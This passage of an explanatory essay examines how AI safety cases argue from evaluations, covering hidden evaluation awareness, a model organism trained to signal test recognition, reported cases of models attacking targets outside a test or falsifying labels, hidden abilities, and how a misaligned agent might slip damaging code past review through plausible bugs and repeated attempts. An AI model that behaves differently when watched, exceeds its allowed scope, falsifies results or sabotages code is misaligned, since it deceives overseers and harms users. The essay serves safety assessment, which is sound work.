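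This check misses awareness that the model does not voice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from the AI Security Institute that such awareness can be common. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% for the older model to 2.3% for the newer one. Someone who looked only at unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

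Asking afterwards might prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while it was working. But Anthropic similarly accepts in the Opus 4.6 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, and predicted that later Opus models would recognise tests more often and mention it less.

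Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for silent awareness of testing in the internal activity of six models whose weights are public. They searched for a pattern that separated benchmark questions from real users' messages, and in every model at least one layer separated the two better than chance. However, a model's internal signal on a given question barely predicted whether it would mention a test (every correlation was below 0.19). The signal may partly reflect differences in how benchmark questions and ordinary messages look, so it does not prove that the models knew they were being tested.

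Positive controls are also useful for checking such detectors, which requires a model whose awareness of tests is already known. Donnelly and colleagues built one by training Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried three families of detection methods, including ten versions of the method that Heidari and colleagues used. None consistently did better than chance at predicting when the symbol would appear.

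The trained model is a fairly narrow control, since it seems to respond to questions that look like an exam. With its standard instructions, it produced the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on almost none of the tasks in two benchmarks for agents. The researchers regard this model as an easy case, which makes the detectors' failure more worrying. A developer who reports that a detector found no hidden awareness should have to show that the detector works on a model that has some.

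The evidence is mixed on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Opus 4.8 but called the trend worth watching. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier Anthropic models did.

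Editing the model's reasoning is a stronger test than sorting the runs afterwards by whether the model voiced suspicion. The runs where it did may also have the strangest scenarios, which could change its behaviour for other reasons. A developer can make a similar comparison without editing the reasoning by running more and less realistic versions of the same task.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 after the testers stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. Its reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated. As with Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, this matters because Astra might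 attack only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. The institute did not know whether this was the case and was running further experiments.

When a model voices awareness of being tested often enough, the test may not settle how it would behave in real use. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, spent three days on Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Heidari and colleagues describe an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of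 a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced awareness too often.

METR found some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer bad signs, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable, but it makes it hard for any model to look safe. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell a better-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, and an ordinary test before release doesn't give them that access.

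### Whether a test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that any of these checks can turn a failed test into an upper bound on a model's abilities. They argue that evaluators have no principled way to know when they have brought out everything it can do. New tools or training could reveal more a month later. A model may also learn during a task, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous job could learn the missing skills while doing it. This is a particular problem for the invented agent, which would work for five days at a time and keep notes between sessions.

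Goemans and colleagues reply that a safety case can allow for some hidden ability. They recommend setting the limit well below the level at which the model would become dangerous, so that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not be enough to cause harm. The case then doesn't have to establish the model's exact maximum ability.

Suppose a developer had decided that GPT-4 Turbo would be dangerous if it could exploit 50% of the vulnerabilities. The first score of 5% would have left a tenfold margin, but better scaffolding would have eliminated it. A margin can cover the small improvements that remain after a thorough effort to elicit the model's capabilities, but it can't replace that effort. The developer also needs to justify the margin's size, for example by showing how much scores on similar tasks rose when other people improved the tools around a model that had already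 been strongly elicited.

The two sides are closer on misuse than they first appear. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if they were better than the attackers at finding its dangerous abilities, though Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that no evaluation yet met this standard. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights, so ruling out misuse also depends on the company's security. Still, a claim that amateurs could not use a securely held model for a particular attack is much easier to defend than a claim about what the model can't do.

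The objection is much stronger for a model that might act against its developers. With Kaur's formula, one failed attempt by a good team can cut the odds of danger ninefold, but that calculation assumes that the reference model resembles the one under test. Developers usually have to create the reference by training a model to do something that people already know how to do, and that model has no reason of its own to hide the ability. If the worry is about an unfamiliar ability, or about a model that does hide one, success with the reference is weak evidence about *q*₁ for the real target.

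METR's three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 20, but METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement mostly on evidence from outside the time-horizon test. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

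## Arguing from tested conditions to new ones

Suppose the hypothetical developer has run enough tasks, the tasks measure what the claim is about, and the agent behaved as it would have if it were not being tested. The developer now knows how the agent behaves on tasks of up to two hours in a sandbox. But the developer's claim is about tasks of up to five days with internet access, so it still needs a reason to expect the same behaviour there.

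### Why a clean result sets no limit elsewhere

More tests of the same sort can't supply that reason, as Kaur shows with a short proof. Call the test distribution *Q* and the deployment distribution *P*, and let *h* be 1 if a task ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't. Then E_Q[*h*] is the failure rate in testing, and E_P[*h*] is the failure rate in use. A run of clean tests puts an upper bound on E_Q[*h*] but none on E_P[*h*]. For example, suppose a system always does harm in some set of situations, *A*, and never does harm anywhere else. If *A* is very rare in testing but nearly constant in use, the system will probably pass the tests and then fail almost every time in use.

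Suppose one test task in a million falls in *A*, while 90% of real tasks do. The developer could run the 600,000 clean tasks that its claim statistically requires and still have a 55% chance of never testing a task in *A*. The failure rate in use would be 90%. The invented tests are worse because the agent never had live internet access in any of them, so running more of them could not reveal what the agent does with that access.

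Few people expect a real system to behave this way, but their confidence comes from something other than the test results. A safety case has to state that source of confidence, and the statement is called the linking premise. Kaur's proof shows that every such case needs a linking premise, but it doesn't show that any particular one is false.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young find two assumptions behind safety questionnaires, one about agent software and one about other situations. Both are linking premises. They mention another in a footnote. An action's consequences depend on how the environment responds, so even a correct prediction of what the agent does may not predict the harm.

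Test designers often leave these premises out. The TrustLLM paper, which presents a questionnaire and has more than 500 citations, describes itself as a comprehensive study of trustworthiness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that the paper's strongest caveat about agents is that using tools raises new concerns, such as how to spot and correct errors in their use. The paper has no general warning that its results might not apply to agents.

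### Reweighting the results for a different mix

The gap is easier to close if the tests and the deployment contain the same kinds of situation in different proportions. The developer can measure the failure rate for each kind, then average those rates using the proportions it expects in use:

E_P[*h*] = Σ *P*(*s*) · E_Q[*h* | *s*]

Here *s* is a kind of situation, *P*(*s*) is its share of real use, and E_Q[*h* | *s*] is its failure rate in the tests. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of short tasks and 2% of long ones.

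| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tests | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29% |
| In the deployment | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 2% = 1.43% |

The agent is the same in both rows, but it fails nearly five times as often in the deployment because its users give it more long tasks.

The formula works only if the failure rate within each kind of situation is the same in use as in the tests, and the tests include every kind of situation that comes up in use.

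Even a small share of untested use can considerably raise the lowest bound on the failure rate that the test results support. If 5% of use is of a kind that nobody tested, the agent might fail every time in that 5%. The results then can't support an overall bound below 5%, even if the agent never fails at anything else. If the other 95% of use follows the 30/70 mix above, the lowest bound the results can support is about 6.4%. To support a lower bound, the developer has to test the missing kind, keep the agent away from it, or give an argument that limits the failure rate there.

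Whether the rates stay the same depends partly on how the developer defines the task categories. If "long" tasks take two hours in the tests and five days in deployment, the 2% rate may be wrong for deployment. Narrower categories make the tasks in each more alike but leave fewer tests per category.

Suppose 36 of the 40 invented tasks took less than an hour and the other four took one to two hours. With no failures, the upper bound is 8% for the shorter tasks and 53% for the longer ones. If 70% of the engineers' tasks took more than an hour, the reweighted bound would be about 39%, compared with 7.2% for all 40 tasks together. The developer could have only about 90% confidence that both separate bounds hold. Even 39% is optimistic, because getting it requires assuming that a five-day task is no riskier than a two-hour one.

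The developer also has to predict the mix of tasks. Engineers may hand over longer jobs as they come to trust the agent, and attackers repeat whatever works. A developer that can't predict the mix can instead use the highest failure rate among the tested kinds of task, because no mix of those kinds can have a higher average. In the example with short and long tasks, that rate is 2%.

### Safety benchmarks and ordinary traffic

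Kaur measured how closely two public sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble what people ask chatbots, using 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations. She scored similarity by the words that prompts share, and separately with a neural network that represents texts by their meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to users' queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

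This gap is unsurprising, because the benchmarks' designers collected harmful requests and most people ask chatbots for something else. Recipe questions would probably also resemble each other more than they resembled general traffic. The figures confirm that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but they don't show how much that matters for safety.

Kaur also measured distances between whole sets of prompts, but these are harder to interpret. The two benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, and they were 0.014 to 0.020 from users' queries. She concludes that both benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region of adversarial prompts, but these distances are weak support for calling them redundant, because the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from users' queries.

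Kaur says the main limitation is that ordinary queries are only part of what a deployed model receives. It also receives deliberate attacks, some of them in other languages, in code or framed as role-play, and claims about catastrophic misuse are mostly about those attacks. An adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether one does, and she thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

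Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar failure rates either. Attackers have obtained harmful answers by putting a request in the past tense, which barely changes its words. A model might also refuse two requests with no words in common because it detects the same danger in both. To use the reweighting formula, a developer needs to group situations by how often the model fails in them, which for untested situations requires some idea of why the model fails.

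### When a pattern has only held so far

Philosophers have argued about how to justify predictions from past cases since David Hume raised the problem in 1739. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, explains Hume's argument using the example of bread. All the bread we have eaten has nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. This assumes that the cases we haven't observed resemble the ones we have, which is known as the Uniformity Principle. Pure reasoning can't prove the principle, because there is no contradiction in the idea that nature might change. Experience can't prove it either, because any argument from experience already relies on it. Hume concluded that we make such predictions out of habit.

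His argument applies to every prediction, including the prediction that a well-built bridge will stand tomorrow, so a reviewer can't use it to choose between safety cases. But it does show that test results never include the premise that links them to new cases. The writer of a safety case has to specify how future cases will resemble past ones and defend that particular resemblance.

Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and then wrings its neck. After 100 days of feeding, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini derived for an observer with no prior opinion would give the chicken a 99% chance of surviving the next day. But an owner who wants a pet and an owner who wants a meal would both feed the chicken every day, so each feeding has a likelihood ratio of 1, and another hundred would not help tell the two owners apart.

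Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that if two explanations imply the same observations, more observations of the same kind can't establish which is correct. Choosing between them requires either a different kind of evidence or a justified assumption that rules one out.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past cases don't determine which pattern to extend. The University of Notre Dame's *Goodman's new riddle of induction* gives his definition of an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so these observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first statement predicts that the next emerald will be green,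 while the second predicts that it will be blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle shows that learning from past cases requires distinguishing "projectible" predicates, which we can extend to new cases, from the rest.

The equivalent hypotheses for an AI agent are much harder to dismiss than the prediction of blue emeralds. In the invented example, the 40 clean tasks fit the statement that the agent respects restrictions, but they fit equally well with the statement that it does so only for the first two hours, or only when it suspects a test. Both alternatives are plausible because models can lose track of their instructions during long runs and can often recognise tests. The developer therefore needs evidence that rules out both alternatives.

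### What makes a pattern a theory

A regularity is a pattern that has held in observed cases. A theory explains why the pattern held, which gives a reason to expect it in some new cases and not in others. The two are easy to confuse because people often state them in the same words. For example, "the agent respects restrictions" could be a summary of 40 tests or a claim about how the agent works.

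Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the claim name a mechanism?
2. Does it state the conditions in which it should stop being true?
3. Does it forbid any results?
4. Has anyone used it to predict results in unfamiliar conditions before seeing them?

The philosopher Karl Popper made the third question famous. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations. The claim that an agent is "generally well behaved, with occasional lapses" is compatible with almost any test result, so it gives a decision-maker very little to rely on. One of Popper's favourite examples was Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that the sun would bend starlight about twice as much as Newton's theory implied. Astronomers tested this during an eclipse in 1919, and finding no bending would have counted heavily against Einstein's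 theory.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, developed a stricter standard called severe testing. A claim meets this standard only if it has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Many successful predictions don't meet the standard, because the result would have been the same even if the claim were false.

The invented developer's premise that a long task is a series of short ones doesn't include a mechanism, but the developer could try to turn it into a theory. Suppose its agent software repeats the user's instructions before every step. The developer could then propose that the agent respects restrictions because it has always just read the instructions, so how long it has worked makes no difference. The theory should no longer hold if the software stops repeating the instructions, or if a long record of failed attempts begins to outweigh them. It predicts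 that the agent will bypass restrictions no more often on the third day than in the first hour. The developer can write down this prediction, then test it on three-day tasks.

Passing that test means little if the test is small. Suppose the theory is false, and the agent bypasses 6% of the restrictions it meets on the third day. If the tasks contain six restrictions that day, the agent has a 69% chance of respecting all of them, so a clean result would be weak evidence for the theory. With 50 restrictions, that chance falls to about 5%. OpenAI's experience with a long-running model that lost track of its instructions also suggests that the developer should expect problems.

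A similar test works for refusals. Kaur distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings from one that avoids the underlying harm. If a developer believes its model avoids the underlying harm, it should predict that the model will also refuse the same requests in the past tense, in other languages and in code. Kaur recommends that developers report how much more often attacks succeed when they come from families absent from earlier testing. A large difference would be evidence that the model had learned to refuse certain wordings.

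Even an incomplete theory can be useful. If the developer knows only that failures depend on how many times a restriction has blocked the agent, it can group its tasks by that number rather than by length, and use the reweighting formula with more confidence that each group's failure rate will stay the same.

### How engineers use theories, and how they overgeneralise

Safety engineers sometimes use the word "theory" in a narrower sense. Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's scheming case using Assurance 2.0, a framework for building and checking safety cases. In that framework, a theory is a self-contained description of a method for assuring safety, together with the argument for why it works. A writer could in principle build much of a safety case by taking theories from a library and filling in the details of the system.

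For example, an engineer could write up a method for calculating an upper bound on the failure rate from a run of trials without failures. Each safety case would fill in the number of trials and the confidence level. The method would be valid only if the trials are independent, the scorers catch every failure, and the tests come from the same distribution as real use. A reviewer would check that the method suited the system and that the case met each condition. If the tests came from a different distribution, the bound could be calculated correctly and still not apply to real use.

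Reusing a theory lets a writer rely on an argument that others have already examined. DeepMind's case cited no existing theories of this kind, but the reviewers found that it relied on several of its own, some implicit.

Traditional safety cases can generalise badly too. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) describes how two reviewers searched three real safety cases for faulty reasoning. One case supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The reviewers found 29 fallacies in its nine pages of diagrams, including four hasty generalisations, which draw a conclusion from too little evidence.

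Another case was a preliminary argument about the safety of Europe's airspace. Both reviewers objected that it inferred the safety of the whole from the safety of its parts. It left out what might happen when a controller in one region handed an aircraft to a controller in the next, so the system as a whole could break the rules even if every region followed them. The invented developer makes the same mistake if it divides a five-day task into two-hour pieces and ignores what the agent carries from one piece to the next.

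The third case, for a radioactive waste store under Switzerland, was the most convincing. Its claim was that the clay would stay stable enough for at least ten million years, and the reviewers agreed on only two fallacies in the case. One of its linking premises, stated openly, was that anyone who disturbs the site in future will have technology not far beyond today's. Greenwell and colleagues thought this assumption was hard to avoid, but noted that unforeseen inventions could undermine the analysis.

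Three cases are too few to show how common these errors are, and two of the three were preliminary. The reviewers also often disagreed, and only one of them flagged any of the four hasty generalisations. The lasting product is the list of 33 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues drew up, several of which apply directly to arguments from evaluations:

- *Unrepresentative sample:* the tests differ from real use in ways that matter.
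- *Anecdotal argument:* the writer shows that a claim holds in some circumstances but gives no reason to extend it to others.
- *Oversimplification:* the evidence comes from a model of the system, such as a simulation, and the writer doesn't show that the model matches the real thing.
- *Arguing from ignorance:* the writer supports a claim by pointing out that nobody has evidence against it.

Greenwell and colleagues make an exception to the last of these, because they consider it legitimate to cite a lack of counter-evidence after a sufficiently exhaustive search for it. An inability argument relies on that exception, so its author has to show that the search was exhaustive enough.

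### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

DeepMind's premise, which Barrett and colleagues call "Theory 1," is that severe harm requires both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. The stealth requirement relies on the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm."

The theory is that oversight is supposed to catch anyone who can't hide their actions extremely well. DeepMind also listed conditions in which this mechanism might fail. An AI might act faster than its overseers, have more opportunities than an employee, or write code that people can't follow. Companies might also watch it less closely to save money. These are plausible reasons for oversight to fail, but they apply rather well to ordinary AI agents, and DeepMind did not resolve these concerns. The reviewers added that human overseers get tired, ignore frequent alerts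 and come to trust automated work too much.

DeepMind did not test the theory in advance on unfamiliar cases. Its argument tree labels the evidence for the claim about people as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph making the analogy with human employees.

The claim that severe harm requires situational awareness is also thinly supported. DeepMind cites two sources as evidence of expert consensus on this, but according to the reviewers, one of the sources also describes failures that don't require situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in its reward.

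The theory does forbid something. If it is right, people without exceptional stealth should not be able to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. Barrett and colleagues looked for cases where they had, and offered two:

- On 19 July 2024, the faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

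Neither case involved any skilled concealment. Someone had access to a powerful system, and the usual controls failed to stop a bad change.

Only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount. But that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm.

Both cases were accidents, though, and DeepMind was worried about deliberate sabotage. They are still relevant because a reviewer who misses an honest mistake in code might also miss an identical one made on purpose. A saboteur would need to write a plausible bug, which takes much less skill than deceiving colleagues for months. If a colleague noticed the bug, the saboteur could say it was an accident.

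However, accidents are a poor guide to how often this would work. Software companies release enormous numbers of changes, and the famous disasters are the few that got through and did great damage. A saboteur has to get a damaging change through on purpose. Planning can also leave traces that an honest mistake doesn't, such as searches for weak points or written reasoning that a monitor can read. An AI that wanted to keep pursuing its goals afterwards would have to avoid blame as well as detection.

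An AI might make up for low odds of success by making more attempts. Suppose ordinary review misses one damaging change in 1,000. An employee who submits five has about a 0.5% chance of getting at least one through. If many copies of a model submit 1,000 between them, the chance is about 63%, unless the rejected changes alert someone first, which depends on how suspicious the company is of ordinary-looking bugs.

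The reviewers also describe a hypothetical failure that is closer to DeepMind's setting. An engineer gives a coding agent access to systems that customers rely on, and the agent submits a change to how they handle traffic. The change passes the automated checks, a person approves it, and a normal variation in load later brings down much of Google Cloud. Stealth and situational awareness would help the agent cause this outage, but the reviewers don't consider either necessary. They rate the scenario moderately plausible without extra safeguards. Because the scenario requires no bad intent, it counts more strongly against DeepMind's broad top-level claim than against its narrower argument about scheming.

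The CrowdStrike outage refutes the claim about people as DeepMind worded it, and makes top human-level stealth look like too high a threshold. It doesn't show how much stealth a misaligned model would need. To investigate this, DeepMind could have staff, or a model acting on instructions, submit damaging changes to a copy of its normal review process, and compare how often crude and well-disguised changes got through. The reviewers ask for this general kind of evidence, on how human reviewers and monitors perform against realistic adversaries. It would be a severe test, because DeepMind would have to lower its threshold if crude changes often got through.

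### When a developer can manage without a mechanism

One might object that this holds AI developers to a higher standard than doctors or engineers. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and researchers still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work. Mukundan and colleagues accept part of the objection, pointing out that something can predict an outcome without causing it and still be useful within a specified setting. For instance, a doctor can use a symptom to diagnose a disease even though the symptom doesn't cause it.

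But these fields have ways to make up for the missing explanation. One is to sample the population the claim is about. To find out whether a drug works in older patients, researchers give it to older patients. Kaur notes that medicine learned to do this properly only after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. She also cites the rule for surrogate endpoints, which are convenient measures, such as blood pressure, that stand in for outcomes such as death. A surrogate supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population.

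The other way is to stay within the tested range. Pilots keep an aircraft within the speeds and altitudes that its makers have tested, and a drug's licence covers particular doses and conditions. Mukundan and colleagues describe a medical AI system that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It performed very well when judged against specialists' diagnoses. They accept this as evidence that it can detect the disease in such photographs, but want further tests before a clinic uses it to guide referrals or treatment.

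They also warn against the common shortcut of splitting one dataset at random and using half for training and half for testing. Both halves can contain the same misleading clues, so a model that relies on them still scores well. Systems that read X-rays, for example, have performed differently from one hospital to another. The invented developer would have a similar problem if the team that wrote its first 40 tasks wrote 40 more.

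AI developers can use either method, but both have drawbacks. To sample real use, the hypothetical developer would have to let the agent do real five-day jobs under close supervision before knowing that this was safe. If the harm was rare, it would also need far more of these jobs than it could run. To stay within the tested range, it would have to limit the agent to two-hour tasks in a sandbox, which would defeat most of the purpose of deploying it.

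Drug trials also have an advantage that AI trials may lack, because a patient's liver processes a drug the same way whether or not a doctor is watching. An agent might behave well during a supervised trial because it recognises the supervision, then behave differently once the engineers check less closely. Even a large sample of real jobs from the trial would then not represent the jobs done under lighter supervision, and the developer would again need an argument about why the agent behaves as it does.

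## Carrying a safety case over to a changed model or setting

All of the invented developer's evidence so far concerns version 1.0 of its model, used by 200 engineers. The developer will soon update the model and find new uses for it, and each time it does, someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), assessors in safety engineering usually either count the old evidence in full, which can make them overconfident, or discard it and repeat the testing. The alternative is to work out what each piece of evidence was about and whether that has changed.

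### A new setting, a new model, or both

If the developer gives version 1.0 to its customer-support staff, only the setting changes. If version 1.1 replaces version 1.0 for the same engineers, only the model changes. Giving version 1.1 to the support staff changes both.

| What changed | Old evidence that may still count | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | What the model can do; its failure rates on kinds of task that also occur in the new setting | New kinds of task, new tools and permissions, and whether the monitor and the human checks cope with the new work |
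| Model | What users ask for; what a bad action could cost; limits on access that hold whatever the model does | What the model can do and tends to do, whether it recognises the tests, and whether the monitor still catches its failures |
| Both | Mainly the test materials and what the developer knows about how well its scorers work | The new model in the new setting |

A failed safety evaluation usually carries over better than a passed one. If version 1.0 could break out of a sandbox, the developer should assume that version 1.1 can too until it has evidence otherwise. If version 1.0 did not break out, that is much weaker evidence about version 1.1, which the developer has probably trained to be more capable.

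When both the model and the setting have changed, it helps to test each change separately. The developer can run version 1.0 on support work and version 1.1 on engineering work to see which change causes any new failures. These tests can still miss a failure that needs both changes, such as a habit that only version 1.1 has and that only customer records bring out. Combining the results also lowers the developer's confidence. If it is 90% confident that the new setting is no worse and 90% confident that the new model is no worse, its confidence that both are true could be as low as 80%, because the two 10% chances of being wrong might not overlap.

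Moving a safety case to another company also changes its setting, and the objections to the case carry over too. RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker, inherited DeepMind's argument that Gemini lacks stealth and situational awareness, along with the objection that both halves of that argument rest on the same method of proxy testing. Barrett and colleagues concluded that many of these objections would be fatal to an argument from inability alone, but that they matter less to RobotCorp because its case relies mainly on its own controls. They saw strong reasons to remove the inability branch altogether. RobotCorp can test its controls in its own setting, so it doesn't have to carry over evidence for them.

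### Conservative Bayesian inference, step by step

Some old evidence will be partly relevant, and the developer can use conservative Bayesian inference to give it partial weight. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor must state how likely every possible failure rate was before the tests. Few people can defend a full set of such beliefs, and when tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on the beliefs they can't justify. In the conservative method, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then draws the least favourable conclusion that fits those beliefs and the data.

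It is easiest to follow with a single setting:

1. *State a partial prior.* The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, and says nothing more about it.
2. *State the claim.* The failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.
3. *Add the record.* The system has completed 200 runs without a failure.
4. *Find the least favourable beliefs that fit step 1.* The 80% all sits at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate it allows. The other 20% sits just above 1 in 1,000.
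5. *Update those beliefs on the record.*

In step 4, it might seem more cautious to put the doubtful 20% at a much higher rate, such as 1 in 10. But a system that bad would almost never complete 200 clean runs, so the record would eliminate that doubt. The doubt that survives best is a rate that only just breaks the claim. The assessor's confidence in the claim after *n* clean runs is then at least

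θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

where θ is the prior confidence (80%), ε is the rate it refers to (1 in 10,000) and *p* is the rate in the claim (1 in 1,000). For 200 clean runs, this comes to 82.7%, so the runs have added less than three percentage points.

To reach 95% confidence, the assessor would need about 1,730 clean runs, roughly 40% fewer than the 2,995 required by the usual zero-failure bound. An assessor who started with only 10% confidence would need about 5,700. Conservative reasoning can therefore require less or more testing than the usual bound, depending on what the assessor already had good reason to believe. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatal car crashes. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver takes 69 million clean miles for someone already 90% confident that it is 100 times safer, and 476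 million for someone only 10% confident of that.

No amount of testing can support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the figure in the prior, because the assessor has said nothing that rules out a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000.

The prior confidence also has to come from a source other than the runs in step 3. For a self-driving car, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from verifying, by traditional methods, a simple backup system that stops the car safely, and from how similar systems have performed. An AI developer might verify an access limit by traditional methods, but it has no comparable record of how often language models that were expected to behave well for five days actually did.

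The least favourable beliefs also depend on the claim, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. If the claim is that the next 1,000 runs will all be clean, the worst rate to assign the doubtful 20% is about 1 in 500, which gives a 79% chance of 1,000 clean runs. Reusing the beliefs from the list above would give 81%. The error is small, but it makes the system look safer than the method allows.

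### Adding the assumption that the new situation is no worse

With two settings, the assessor must also judge how confident they are that the failure rate in the new setting is no higher than in the old one. This no-worse-than-before assumption lets old runs count towards the new claim. Regulators often use similar ideas, such as "substantial equivalence" for products that the US Food and Drug Administration reviews. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that such rules don't specify how much weight the assumption should have once new test results come in.

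Their example, from August 2026, is a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there, unchanged, in summer. Adverse situations make up 14% of what it meets in winter and 9% in summer, and partly for this reason they assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse. The percentages support that belief, but the 90% figure isn't derived from them. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The claim is that the summer rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

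Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 84.4% after 200 clean summer runs and no winter runs. Adding 1,000 clean winter runs raises it to about 89.9%, after which it levels off. They estimate that the 1,000 winter runs raise confidence about as much as 120 summer runs would.

Those figures look too high for the assumptions behind them. With no winter runs, the problem is the single-setting one above, for which the answer was 82.7%. The method promises the lowest confidence that any permitted set of beliefs would give, so one permitted set that gives a lower figure is enough to show that a published figure is not the lowest. Here is one:

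| Share of belief | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Is summer no worse? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 10% | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | No | No |

These beliefs satisfy every stated assumption. The rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 with 80% confidence in each season, and summer is no worse with 90% confidence. After 200 clean summer runs, they give the following results:

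| Clean winter runs | Published confidence | Confidence from the beliefs above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| 1,000 | about 89.9% | 84.7% |
| 10,000 | none given | 75.5% |

The row with a 100% failure rate in winter makes no sense for a car that drives, and the first winter run without a failure rules it out. But replacing it with a rate barely above 1 in 10,000 raises the figure for 1,000 winter runs only to about 86%. The paper omits its proof, so a further assumption in the calculation may explain the difference. As published, the example shows how the method works, but a developer shouldn't copy its numbers into a safety case.

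Both sets of figures do agree that the old record is worth something, though far less than the same number of new runs.

### Why a longer old record doesn't help for ever

The figure falls from 84.7% to 75.5%, even though the car completed another 9,000 runs without a failure, because a very long clean record in winter favours the possibility that the car never fails in winter. A car with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have only about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 winter runs without a failure, compared with 100% for a car that never fails. In the table of beliefs, the only row in which the car never fails in winter is the one in which summer is worse, so a longer clean winter record moves more weight to that row.

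Winter runs can't test whether summer is worse, so the assessor's 10% doubt about that remains until the assessor finds evidence that bears on it.

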